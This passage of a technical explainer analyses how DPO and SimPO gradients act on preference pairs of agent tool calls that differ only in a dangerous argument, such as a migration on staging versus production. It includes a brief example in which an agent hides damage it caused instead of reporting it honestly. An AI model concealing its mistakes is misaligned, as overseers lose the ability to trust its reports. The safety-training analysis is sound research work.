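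A larger $\beta$ reduces the change needed to reach a given preference probability. At $\beta = 0.5$, a probability of 0.95 requires the log-odds to rise by only 5.9 nats, which multiplies the odds by 19², or 361.

The network's structure also limits the gap between the logits for `staging` and `production`. Each logit is the inner product of the hidden state at that position and the token's unembedding vector. Many current models first rescale the hidden state to a roughly fixed length, so the gap between two logits cannot exceed that length times the distance between the two tokens' vectors. If the vectors for `staging` and `production` are close together, training has to move them apart to produce a very large gap.

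Other examples in the dataset can also reduce the shift. Suppose some users ask for a migration on production, and their pairs have `production` as the chosen value and `staging` as the rejected one. Razin and colleagues (2024) derive how one pair affects the chosen token of another. In their simplified model, the effect is proportional to a coefficient times the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states. With the probabilities from the table, the coefficient is +0.5 for another pair that favours `staging` and −0.5 for one that favours `production`.

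If the hidden states were identical, the effects of equally weighted pairs of the two kinds would cancel. The margin can grow only through the parts of the hidden state that differ, which ideally encode the database the user asked for. Opposing pairs therefore limit the shift and also prevent the model from lowering the loss by always writing `staging`.

The other tokens in the calls can also raise or lower the margin, which changes how much the first differing token must contribute.

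### When the chosen token is sure to gain

Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token gains probability in a restricted case. In their Theorem 1, each response is a single token, the hidden state $h$ is frozen, and training changes only the last layer, which contains the token vectors. They also assume that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones. The gradients of the two log-probabilities, $g_+$ and $g_-$, then satisfy

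$$\langle g_+, g_- \rangle = -\frac{1}{M}\lVert h \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert g_+ \rVert^2 = \lVert g_- \rVert^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\lVert h \rVert^2$$

The chosen token gains probability whenever $\langle g_+, g_- \rangle$ is smaller than $\lVert g_+ \rVert^2$. This always holds here, because the inner product is negative and the squared norm is positive.

The even spread is a strong assumption for a tool argument, where one value is usually far more likely than the rest. If a third token has probability 0.9 and the two database names have 0.05 each, the inner product is positive. The conclusion still holds, because Razin and colleagues show that with a frozen hidden state the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to $(1 - p_+ + p_-)\lVert h \rVert^2$, whatever the probabilities are. This is the two-logit result multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state.

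In Corollary 2, Yuan and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to longer responses that differ only at their last token. The theorem's result still holds for that token, but the whole chosen response may lose probability because the update can make the shared prefix less likely. They note that this is more probable when the prefix is long.

In their last-layer model, this drift is tiny for a JSON prefix because neither database name is likely to appear there. If the probabilities of the two names differ by an average of one in 100,000 over 250 tokens, and no hidden state is longer than $h$, the drift is at most $0.0025\lVert h \rVert^2$. Under their even-spread assumption, the gain at the last token is $\lVert h \rVert^2$.

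Yuan and colleagues also tested the one-token case on GPT-2 small, with all layers trainable. They first trained it on the sentiment task, then used DPO with "Positive" and "Negative" as the answers. The chosen answer gained probability, and the gradients for the two answers soon pointed in partly opposite directions. When both responses had identical words after the label, the chosen response lost probability.

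### How a third token can gain

Once training can change the hidden state $h$, the two-logit picture no longer holds. If $W_v$ is the vector of token $v$, then $z_v = \langle W_v, h \rangle$, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is $\langle W_+ - W_-, h \rangle$. Training increases this difference by moving $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, which changes the logit of every token whose vector has a component in that direction.

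A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows what can go wrong. The vectors are (1, 0) for `staging`, (1, −1) for `production` and (0, 2) for the third token, so the difference $W_+ - W_-$ is (0, 1). The table shows the effect of moving the hidden state a small step in this direction, with the same starting probabilities as before and the vectors held fixed.

| | `staging` (0.6) | `production` (0.1) | third token (0.3) |
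|---|---|---|---|
| Logit change | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The chosen token now loses probability, but the rejected token loses more, so the margin still grows and the training loss falls. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement.

This happens because the two names share the first coordinate. That coordinate alone gives `staging` its high logit, but it cancels in the subtraction. The subtraction leaves only the direction that separates the two names, and the third token lies further along that direction than `staging` does.

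Razin and colleagues combine both kinds of change in one formula. They treat the hidden state as something that training can adjust directly, and they assume very small steps. For a pair of single tokens, the chosen token's log-probability then changes at the rate

$$\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\Big[(1 - p_+ + p_-)\lVert h \rVert^2 + \Big\langle W_+ - \sum_v p_v W_v,\; W_+ - W_- \Big\rangle\Big]$$

The first term comes from changing the token vectors and always favours the chosen token. The second comes from moving the hidden state and can have either sign. It tends to be lower when $W_+$ and $W_-$ point in similar directions, and when tokens that are already likely have vectors aligned with $W_+ - W_-$. The direction of $W_+ - W_-$ also determines which other tokens gain most.

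The formula doesn't settle which term wins in a real network, where training can move the hidden state only through shared weights.

### What happened to single tokens in experiments

Razin and colleagues trained three models on questions that ask whether the model would make a given statement. Each response was one token. After a short round of ordinary training on the chosen answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with $\beta$ at 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts per word pair and left out runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table gives average probabilities. A space just inside the opening quotation mark means that the token begins with a space.

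| Model | Chosen / rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No", but also "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" |
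| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two words were similar in meaning, such as "No" and "Never", probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues call this catastrophic displacement and connect it to the geometry of the token vectors. For all of these pairs, most of the difference between the two vectors, $W_+ - W_-$, was at right angles to the chosen token's vector.

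These falls are the largest between any two steps of a run, so they may not reflect the state at the end of training. In the OLMo runs with "No" and "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25 it was no longer among the top three gainers in any run, while " no" had gained 0.90. In the Llama runs, "Sure" ended 0.86 above its starting value. Some of the most alarming shifts were therefore brief, but a developer who stopped a run during one would have kept it.

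A lasting shift in probability to another spelling is harmless in conversation, where "Yes" and " yes" mean the same thing. In a tool call, `" staging"` with a leading space is a different string from `"staging"`, and a strict service would reject it. Software that allows only values from the schema would block this error, but it would not help if the probability moved to another allowed database.

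Razin and colleagues tested answer words rather than arguments, and they trained on one prompt at a time, an extreme setting. Yuan and colleagues used many prompts in their test of GPT-2, and the chosen answer gained probability. Each label in their test was right for some prompts and wrong for others, so the pairs partly opposed one another. That may partly explain why the two results differ, though the models and training settings differed too.

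### What later work has added

Researchers still disagree about why chosen responses lose probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute it to a "squeezing effect", in which lowering an unlikely token's probability moves probability mainly to the tokens that are already most likely. The +0.6 and +0.3 in the second row of the first table illustrate this. They use the effect to explain why running DPO for too long makes even desired outputs less likely.

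Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the full explanation, because when the hidden state is frozen, the chosen half of the update offsets squeezing and the chosen token never loses probability. Later papers do not always distinguish squeezing from likelihood displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same effect. It attributes this effect to the rejected half of the update, which grows quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids such regions.

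*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers evidence that a DPO update spreads to similar text. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Lightly edited versions of the chosen response also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. In a tool call, this spread could help if values similar to the chosen argument are also safe.

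The proposed remedies conflict to different degrees with using pairs that differ in only one argument. Razin and colleagues recommend choosing pairs whose responses are sufficiently distinct. They rank pairs by a similarity score, calculated by summing the hidden states of each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. In one experiment, they adjusted the scores for response length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores.

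This score cannot detect the problem at the argument itself. If two calls differ only at their last token, the model predicts every token in both from the same hidden states, so the score is exactly zero. The relevant measure here is the comparison of token vectors in the one-token formula.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) rejects discarding difficult pairs and trains on them differently. Its method outperformed two earlier remedies, one of which adds a term that directly raises the chosen response's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. An overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still lists similar responses as a suspected cause, but notes that researchers have measured similarity in different ways.

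### Values that span several tokens

So far each database name has been one token. Suppose instead that the tokeniser splits `staging` into `st` and `aging`, and `production` into `prod` and `uction`. The two-logit update now applies to `st` and `prod`. `aging` and `uction` follow different text, so their normalisers no longer cancel.

At each later position, the loss pushes the token's own logit up in the chosen call or down in the rejected call, with strength $k(1 - p)$. After `prod`, the model may give `uction` a probability of 0.999, so the push on `uction` is a thousandth of the push on `prod`. The same holds for `aging` after `st`. When the first token almost determines the rest of the value, that token gets nearly all of the update.

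The push on a chosen token shrinks as the token becomes more probable, while the push on a rejected token grows towards 1 as the token becomes less probable. A continuation such as `uction` starts so close to certainty that this growth takes a long time to matter.

Addresses and account numbers are less predictable. Suppose a builder invents a dangerous address of eight tokens, and the model gives each of the last seven a probability of 0.1 given the tokens before it. If training could set every logit separately, each position would add to the margin in proportion to the squared length of its logit gradient. The first differing token would contribute 2, and the other seven would contribute at least 0.81 each, or about 5.7 in total. Most of the early growth in the margin would then come from teaching the model not to continue a wrong address it has already begun.

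Preference training can lower the probability of one exact dangerous address but do less to stop the model from starting the address wrongly, which could lead to a different dangerous value. Microsoft's one-token pairs for phi-4 avoid this problem because they end at the first difference.

The first differing token is also special in the analysis by Razin and colleagues, because it is the only differing token that the model predicts from the same hidden state in both calls. $W_+$ and $W_-$ therefore conflict only there. Each later token of the chosen value has its own hidden state, and moving that state directly can only raise the token's probability. The later tokens of the two values still affect one another through the last layer, and the effect is stronger when their hidden states are similar and the model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

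## What happens to the identical tokens after the argument?

After the database name, both calls continue with `", "drop_existing": true}}`. Unlike the tokens in the shared prefix, these do not cancel, because the model predicts them after `staging` in one call and after `production` in the other. Their gradients are similar but not equal, so DPO's subtraction leaves a remainder. The remainder is tiny for closing brackets, which the model predicts almost with certainty in either call. It can be large for a later argument such as `drop_existing`, and it can make a correct value less likely.

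### Why the terms stay in the update

Suppose the model gives `true` a probability of 0.6 after `staging` and 0.3 after `production`, because people delete tables more often on a test copy. With $k = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ as before, the chosen call pushes the logit of `true` up with strength $k(1 - 0.6) = 0.4k$, and the rejected call pushes it down with strength $k(1 - 0.3) = 0.7k$. The two pushes would cancel only if they were equally strong and acted on the parameters in the same way.

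None of this affects the loss at first, because the margin starts at zero. It does affect the gradient, which depends on how the margin would change as the weights change. If training later raises the probability of `true` to 0.65 after `staging` and lowers it to 0.2 after `production`, that token alone adds 0.49 to the margin.

### A theorem about the suffix

Theorem 3 of Yuan and colleagues covers two responses of equal length that differ in one token, with identical text before and after it. After one DPO step, the log-probability of the chosen response's tokens is unchanged before the difference, rises at the difference and falls at every position after it. A longer suffix therefore lowers the chosen response's total log-probability more.

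Let $y$ be the suffix token at some position. Write $p_v$ for the probability of token $v$ there in the chosen call and $q_v$ for its probability in the rejected call. In units of $k$, the log-probability of $y$ in the chosen call changes by approximately

$$(1 - p_y)(q_y - p_y) - \sum_{v \neq y} p_v\,(q_v - p_v)$$

Whether this is negative depends on an assumption that Yuan and colleagues take from Pal and colleagues, that the chosen context predicts the suffix at least as well as the rejected context does. This means that $y$ is at least as probable in the chosen context, and every other token is at most as probable. Both parts of the formula then lower the log-probability.

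This condition is strict for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, since a single alternative that is slightly more probable after `staging` breaks it. The sum can still be negative when a few tokens violate the condition. Suppose `true`, `false` and `null` have probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 after `staging`, and 0.3, 0.695 and 0.005 after `production`. The token `null` violates the condition, but `true` still changes by about −0.24.

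A second assumption appears only in the proof. The theorem gives each context its own logits after the difference, but the proof subtracts the two gradients entry by entry, as if both were gradients of the same logits. If the contexts had the same logits, they would also have the same probabilities, and the change would be zero. The calculation makes sense if the logits have a trainable part that both contexts share and a fixed part that differs. Training then moves both sets of logits by the same amount from different starting points.

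The result reverses if the two contexts share nothing. The rejected call then cannot affect the chosen call's suffix, so training on the chosen call makes all of its suffix tokens more probable.

### How large the change is

With only two possible tokens at a position, the formula becomes simple. If the suffix token has probability $p$ after `staging` and $q$ after `production`, its log-probability in the chosen call changes by

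$$2(1-p)(q-p)$$

under the theorem's shared adjustment, and by $2(1-p)^2$ if the contexts are separate. The table applies both versions to four cases, in units of $k$, and gives the corresponding changes in the rejected call.

| Probability after `staging` / `production` | Shared: chosen call | Shared: rejected call | Separate: chosen call | Separate: rejected call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.95 | −0.0008 | −0.004 | +0.0002 | −0.005 |
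| 0.6 / 0.3 | −0.24 | −0.42 | +0.32 | −0.98 |
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.98 | −0.98 |
| 0.3 / 0.6 | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.98 | −0.32 |

The first row resembles a closing quotation mark or bracket, though a well-trained agent would usually be even more certain. Under the shared adjustment, it would take 300 such tokens to match the fall in the second row, which has the probabilities assumed for `true`. The number of tokens after the argument is a poor guide to the size of the problem, because one uncertain value can matter more than several lines of punctuation.

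The loss at `true` can outweigh the gain at the database name. An agent that writes `staging` with probability 0.90 and `production` with 0.02 gains $1 - 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.12$ at the name, if training can set each score separately. It loses 0.24 at `true`, so the correct call as a whole becomes less probable even though the agent gets better at naming the database. In use, after picking staging, the agent would more often leave the old tables in place, which would spoil the clean test the user wanted.

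In the last row, the theorem's assumption about which context predicts the suffix better is false. For example, the tool might have a later argument, `require_approval`, that both calls set to `true`. A sensible agent would ask for approval more often in production than on staging. Under the shared adjustment, training then makes `true` more likely in both calls. Whether training makes the identical tokens more or less likely depends on the probabilities the model already assigns them with each database, which the builder of the pair may never have checked.

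### Between shared and separate contexts

Real models lie somewhere between the two versions in the table. A simplified model in which the hidden states are frozen and training changes only the last layer gives a rough idea of where the sign changes. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of the hidden states from which the model predicts the suffix token in the two calls. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the two states have the same length, and if we ignore updates from other positions, the change in the chosen call is proportional to

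$$2(1-p)\big[(1-p) - \rho\,(1-q)\big]$$

Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the shared version, and 0 gives the separate one. The suffix token loses probability in the chosen call if $\rho$ is greater than $(1-p)/(1-q)$. That threshold is 0.20 for the near-certain token in the first row and 0.57 for `true` in the second. In the last row it is 1.75, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the token always gains probability.

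The two contexts of `drop_existing` differ in one word and may share thousands of others. Their hidden states are probably similar at a comma or a field name, but may be less similar just before `true` or `false`, because the database name is relevant to whether the old tables should be dropped. To see what happens in a particular agent, a builder can log the probability of the `drop_existing` value in both calls during training.

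In the separate version, the database name contributes 2 units to the margin's growth at the first step, while the `true` token contributes 0.32 in the chosen call and 0.98 in the rejected one. About 30% of the early growth therefore comes from making deletion less likely after the agent has already written `production`. This does nothing to stop the agent from naming production, but it could be a useful second safeguard, since a migration in production that keeps the old tables does less damage.

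### The test on GPT-2

In a 2024 sentiment experiment, Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. They used short statements such as "1 week to my Birthday!" and four response formats, not all of them one-word answers. The chosen response always named the correct sentiment.

| Format | Chosen response | Log-probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | rose |
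| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | did not rise |

The cosine similarity between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses fell below zero for one-word answers, was positive with the short suffix, and was higher with the long one. With the long suffix, the gradients for just the words "positive" and "negative" still pointed in partly opposite directions.

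More identical words after the label went with a larger fall, which fits the theorem, but the explanation is less well supported. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient condition held for both the short and the long suffix. When it holds, the chosen response should gain probability, but they observed a fall in both cases. They suggest that the first-order approximation behind the condition may be too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition describes how a pair's own update affects that pair, whereas a training run adds up the updates from many pairs.

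The log-probability curves also cover complete responses, so they do not show how much of the fall came from the words "sentiment based on my judgement" and how much from the label itself. The label can lose probability too once training changes the hidden states.

The experiment also differs from tool calls because every response in a given format ended in the same words, which GPT-2 could probably predict with little uncertainty after ordinary training on the task. Those words are more like closing brackets than like `drop_existing`. The calculation predicts the largest changes for later values that could plausibly be right after one label and wrong after the other, but the experiment included no such values.

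When Yuan and colleagues trained two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with DPO on summaries of online posts, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses also tended to fall together. The summaries in a pair can differ throughout, so this result gives no separate evidence about a shared suffix.

### Does the suffix dilute the signal?

The team behind the near-identical JSON records for clinical messages and scientific abstracts gave the problem a name in 2026. They start from the gradient that remains once the shared prefix has cancelled, and split it into two sums:

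$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \;\propto\; -\,(G_{\text{crit}} + G_{\text{non}})$$

$G_{\text{crit}}$ collects the terms for critical tokens, which determine whether a record is correct, such as labels, quoted passages and links between records. $G_{\text{non}}$ collects the terms for all other tokens, which are brackets, commas, quotation marks, field names and other formatting. Each sum adds the gradients from the correct output and subtracts those from the rejected one. Since formatting makes up most of the output, the team argues that much of a standard DPO update can go to tokens that do not matter. They call this gradient dilution.

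The paper also includes heat maps of how the gradient was divided during training among critical tokens, JSON punctuation and other formatting. Ordinary DPO and several of its variants put a visible share on the two formatting groups. The paper's own method, which adds a term to raise low probabilities on correct tokens, moved a larger share to the critical tokens.

The measurements support the claim that formatting tokens receive some of the update. The argument from token counts is less convincing, because the push on a token's logit depends on how uncertain the model is about that token. If 100 formatting tokens each have a probability of 0.999, the chosen call pushes each one's logit up by only $0.001k$. These pushes add up to $0.1k$, a tenth of the push on the logit of `staging`.

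The share also depends on whether one measures it before or after subtracting one call's push from the other's. For the `true` token, the separate pushes of 0.4 and 0.7 add up to 1.1, but subtracting them leaves 0.3 if both act on the same parameters. For the shared prefix, the separate pushes can be large even though they cancel exactly. A heat map of gradient sizes can therefore highlight tokens that have little or no effect on the final update.

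The formatting tokens take nothing away from the critical ones, although the word "dilution" also suggests that they do. The two contributions are summed, so adding $G_{\text{non}}$ leaves $G_{\text{crit}}$ unchanged. At the start of training, the push on `staging` is the same whether one token or 1,000 tokens follow it.

The critical term can still weaken indirectly, because the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ shrinks as the margin grows, whatever the cause. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the suffix alone supplies a margin of 10 nats, the push on the database name is a little over half as strong as at the start, even if the model has not yet learned anything about databases.

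Gradient clipping has a more direct effect. Many training programs cap the length of the whole gradient and scale it down if it exceeds the cap. Suppose the critical part has length 2, the rest has length 1.5, and the two are at right angles, so the total length is 2.5. With a cap of 1, the program multiplies everything by 0.4, which leaves the critical part with a length of 0.8. Without the other tokens, the critical part would have a length of 1 after clipping.

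The summed gradients from the formatting tokens and the critical tokens may also push shared weights in opposing directions, so that the first partly cancels the second. Raising the learning rate could compensate for a diluted signal, but it would also amplify this interference.

A call that sets `drop_existing` wrongly is a wrong call, so the division into critical and non-critical tokens counts `true` as critical, even though both calls agree on it. $G_{\text{crit}}$ therefore contains `true` as well as the database name, although the pair provides information only about which name to prefer. An update concentrated entirely on critical tokens could still lower the probability of a correct later value.

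The same team calls the token-level counterpart of likelihood displacement preferred-token erosion. A correct token can lose probability as long as other tokens offset the loss in the margin. Suppose `true` falls from 0.6 to 0.45 after `staging`, which lowers the chosen call's log-probability by 0.29 nats. If the database name has gained a margin of 1.44 and nothing else has changed, the total margin is still 1.15 and the training loss has improved. The team expects erosion to be most harmful for rare labels, where the model is least sure of the correct answer. The two-token calculation also indicates that uncertain tokens can lose the most.

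### Putting the dangerous argument last

The order of the arguments offers a simple way to avoid most of these effects. The following is an inference from the derivation, and none of the experiments above tests it. If `database` comes last, the chosen call reads:

```
{"name": "run_migration", "arguments": {"drop_existing": true, "database": "staging"}}
```

The field `drop_existing` and its value are now part of the shared prefix, so their terms cancel exactly. Only `"}}` follows the database name. An agent that writes valid JSON predicts those characters with near certainty after either name, so their terms are negligible. The function still receives the same values, because software that reads JSON normally ignores the order of named fields.

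The order of the arguments matters because the model writes from left to right. If `database` comes first, the model can use the name when it predicts whether to delete the old tables. If `database` comes last, the model has to commit to deletion before it names the target. That may be an advantage for this tool, because the model then predicts the database name with `true` already in its context. For another tool, the later argument may make sense only once the earlier one is known, as with a file name that depends on the folder.

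The agent must also use the same order when it runs. Pairs with `database` last train the model on what to write after `"drop_existing": true, "database": "`. If the agent still writes the database first, it will predict the name in a different context, so the training may carry over only partly. The pairs will not train the agent to use the new order, because the order is part of the prefix and has no term of its own in the loss. Builders would have to change the tool's schema and, if the agent does not follow it reliably, train the agent on correct calls in the new order before preference training.

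Only one argument can come last, so putting the dangerous argument last does not help with every dangerous value in a tool that has several. Opposing preference pairs may help with harmless arguments that come later. For example, a `timeout` value might have a probability of 0.6 after `staging` and 0.3 after `production`. A pair that favours `staging` pushes the value's logit up by 0.4 in the first context and down by 0.7 in the second, a net change of −0.3 in whatever the two contexts share. A pair from a user who really wants production reverses the roles, giving a net change of +0.3. If the probabilities are the same for both users' requests, the two net changes cancel at the start of training.

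Using an opposing pair would not be a good idea for `drop_existing`, because the chosen call would have to delete the tables in production. No builder should label that call as better without a very good reason.

### Later turns and tool outputs

After a tool call, the software returns a result, and the agent usually reads it and continues writing. If a preference pair includes everything up to the end of the task, the text after the database name may run to thousands of tokens. Much of that text will differ between the two responses, because a migration on staging and one in production return different results and require different next steps.

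*Davinci-Tool* (Xiaoyang Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not Hui Yuan, first author of the GPT-2 work) cuts its pairs off much earlier. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter agent in simulated environments that software can reset to an earlier state. After the agent attempts a task, the software returns to up to ten points in that attempt, and at each one the agent samples two alternative turns. A turn is one message from the agent, including any tool calls in it. The agent then continues from each alternative to the end of the task, always choosing the most probable next token, and a program checks whether it has met every requirement.

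Of two turns taken from the same point, the one that led to success becomes the chosen response and the one that led to failure becomes the rejected response. Only these two turns enter the DPO loss. The agent's later actions are used to label them.

The procedure produced 1,150 pairs. The shared history before the turn averaged about 3,340 tokens, while the chosen and rejected turns averaged 68 and 70. Leaving out the later turns changes the update, but moving the shared history into the prompt does not. The team had first trained the agent on demonstrations with about nine agent turns each, so if the pairs had contained complete attempts, text from later turns could easily have outweighed a 70-token decision.

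DPO on these pairs improved the agent's score on three tests of tool use:

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues do not report a run that also included the later turns in the loss, so their gains show that short pairs can work, but not that they work better than long ones. Their pairs were also less closely matched than the staging example, since two sampled turns can differ in their choice of tool or in several arguments. The turns contain about 1.1 to 1.2 calls on average. When a turn has a second call, that call comes after the first difference, and its terms stay in the loss.

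Tool outputs need separate treatment because the agent does not write them. Suppose the migration tool returns a list of the tables it has rebuilt. If the loss covered that list, the chosen side would train the model to predict it after a call to staging, and the rejected side would train the model not to predict the corresponding list from production. Neither is relevant to which database the agent names. In the first, supervised stage of training, the Davinci-Tool team kept tool outputs in the context but left them out of the loss, so the agent could learn to respond to results without learning to produce them.

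Scoring the agent's own later turns carries a more serious risk. Suppose that after the call to production, the agent notices that the live tables are gone, stops, and tells the user what it did. In a pair of complete attempts, that honest report is part of the rejected response, so DPO would lower its probability along with that of the dangerous call, even though the agent should write such a report. Ending the pair at the faulty call avoids this. To train the report as well, a builder can add a separate pair that starts after the mistake, with the honest account as the chosen response and a message that hides the damage as the rejected one.

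## Does the length of the call change the strength of the safety signal?

In standard DPO, the push on the dangerous argument is equally strong after 30 shared tokens and after 390. Some other losses divide each call's log-probability by its number of tokens (length normalisation), so the push weakens as the call gets longer. Under these losses, the shared prefix also no longer cancels if the two calls differ in length.

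### Summed log-probabilities

DPO sums the log-probabilities of a call's tokens without dividing by the call's length. Suppose one pair has 40-token calls and another has 400-token calls, with the extra 360 tokens all in the shared prefix. The log-probabilities of those extra tokens cancel between the two calls in the pair, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 both pairs start with a push of 0.05 on the logits of `staging` and `production`. If the extra tokens came after the database name, they would add their own terms, but the initial push on the name would still be 0.05.

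Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, warn that longer responses get larger updates in DPO and can dominate training. That is a fair description of chat responses, which usually differ from the first few words onward. When two tool calls differ in only one argument, only the tokens from the first difference onward contribute to the update, however long the call is.

### Dividing by the length

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, is the best-known loss with length normalisation. It has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses. With $T^+$ and $T^-$ for the lengths of the chosen and rejected calls, the loss for one pair is

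$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(M - \gamma), \qquad M = \frac{\beta}{T^+}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T^-}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target that $M$ should exceed. The gradient resembles DPO's, except that each side has its own divisor:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - M)\left[\frac{1}{T^+}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{T^-}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

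Meng and colleagues had good reasons to divide by length. A longer text usually has a lower total log-probability, so when the better response is the longer one, a loss that compares totals without a reference model has to inflate the probability of long responses. When they removed the division from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, one Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. DPO scored 15.1% in the same setting.

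SimPO is still in use. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, calls it one of the most popular preference methods and builds on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* teaches it and lists the built-in normalisation among its advantages over DPO.

The evidence for that advantage comes from chat responses, whose lengths vary widely. Two tool calls that differ in one argument have nearly the same length, so there is little length bias to correct. Meng and colleagues also say that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety, and that their training data mainly concerned helpfulness.

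### The same argument in a longer call

If both calls have $T$ tokens, the two divisors are equal and the prefix cancels just as it does in DPO. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{T}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x, s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^- \mid x, s)\big]$$

The prefix tokens add nothing to the update, but they still count towards $T$. The coefficient on the database name is $\beta/40$ in a 40-token call and $\beta/400$ in a 400-token call, before multiplying by the common factor $\sigma(\gamma - M)$.

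SimPO compensates for the division by length with a larger $\beta$. Meng and colleagues used 2.0 or 2.5 in their main experiments and 10 in a later one. For DPO, they searched values between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the initial push on the logit of `staging`, ignoring the suffix, if the model gives `staging` a probability of 0.90 and `production` 0.02.

| Loss | 40-token calls | 400-token calls |
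|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| SimPO, $\beta$ = 2.5, $\gamma$ = 1.4 | 0.048 | 0.0050 |
| SimPO, $\beta$ = 10, $\gamma$ = 3 | 0.22 | 0.024 |

With the middle setting, which Meng and colleagues used for a Llama 3 model, SimPO and DPO give about equally strong signals in the short call. In the long call, SimPO's signal is a tenth as strong.

The weaker push also lasts longer. SimPO's factor $\sigma(\gamma - M)$ falls to one half only when $M$ reaches $\gamma$. For calls of equal length, this requires a gap between the two log-probabilities of

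$$\frac{\gamma T}{\beta} = \frac{1.4 \times 400}{2.5} = 224 \text{ nats}$$

Two unrelated 400-token responses could reach this gap with an average difference of 0.56 nats per token. If the responses differ only in one database name, the odds of `staging` against `production` must reach about $10^{97}$. The model never gets there in practice, so the factor hardly shrinks. When the gap has grown by 29.4 nats, DPO's push has fallen from 0.05 to 0.005, while SimPO's has fallen only from 0.0050 to 0.0048. The two losses then push about equally hard, but SimPO needs many more steps to reach that point.

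### What a larger beta can repair

For calls of equal length $T$, SimPO's loss depends on $\beta$ and $T$ only through $\beta/T$. If every call in the dataset has 400 tokens, raising $\beta$ from 2.5 to 25 gives the same loss as 40-token calls at 2.5. A higher learning rate would also help correct for length. Adam, the optimiser that Meng and colleagues used, makes part of this correction automatically because it divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size.

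No single $\beta$ can do this when call lengths vary within a dataset, because the coefficient on the argument is always ten times as large in a 40-token call as in a 400-token one. With $\beta$ at 25 and $\gamma$ still at 1.4, the initial pushes in the example become 0.17 for the short pair and 0.048 for the long one. The difference narrows only because the short pair already exceeds its target at the start of training, which weakens its push. A dangerous value in a long script or detailed configuration would still count for less than the same value in a short command, even though it might do just as much damage.

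A builder could multiply each pair's loss by its length to offset the division, or use a summed loss in the first place.

### When the calls differ in length

Splitting each call into the shared prefix $s$ and the rest shows what happens when $T^+$ and $T^-$ are not equal. The bracket in SimPO's gradient becomes

$$\left(\frac{1}{T^+} - \frac{1}{T^-}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x) + \frac{1}{T^+}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x, s) - \frac{1}{T^-}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^- \mid x, s)$$

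Each prefix token therefore has the coefficient

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{T^+} - \frac{1}{T^-}\right)$$

This agrees with the general form given by Yuan and colleagues, in which the ratio of the chosen coefficient to the rejected one in SimPO is $T^-/T^+$. The coefficients are equal only if the chosen and rejected responses have the same length.

Suppose the chosen call has 400 tokens, the rejected call has 402, and they share the first 390. This can happen simply because the tokeniser splits the dangerous value into two more pieces than the safe one. Each prefix token then has a coefficient of

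$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{400} - \frac{1}{402}\right) \approx 0.0000124\,\beta$$

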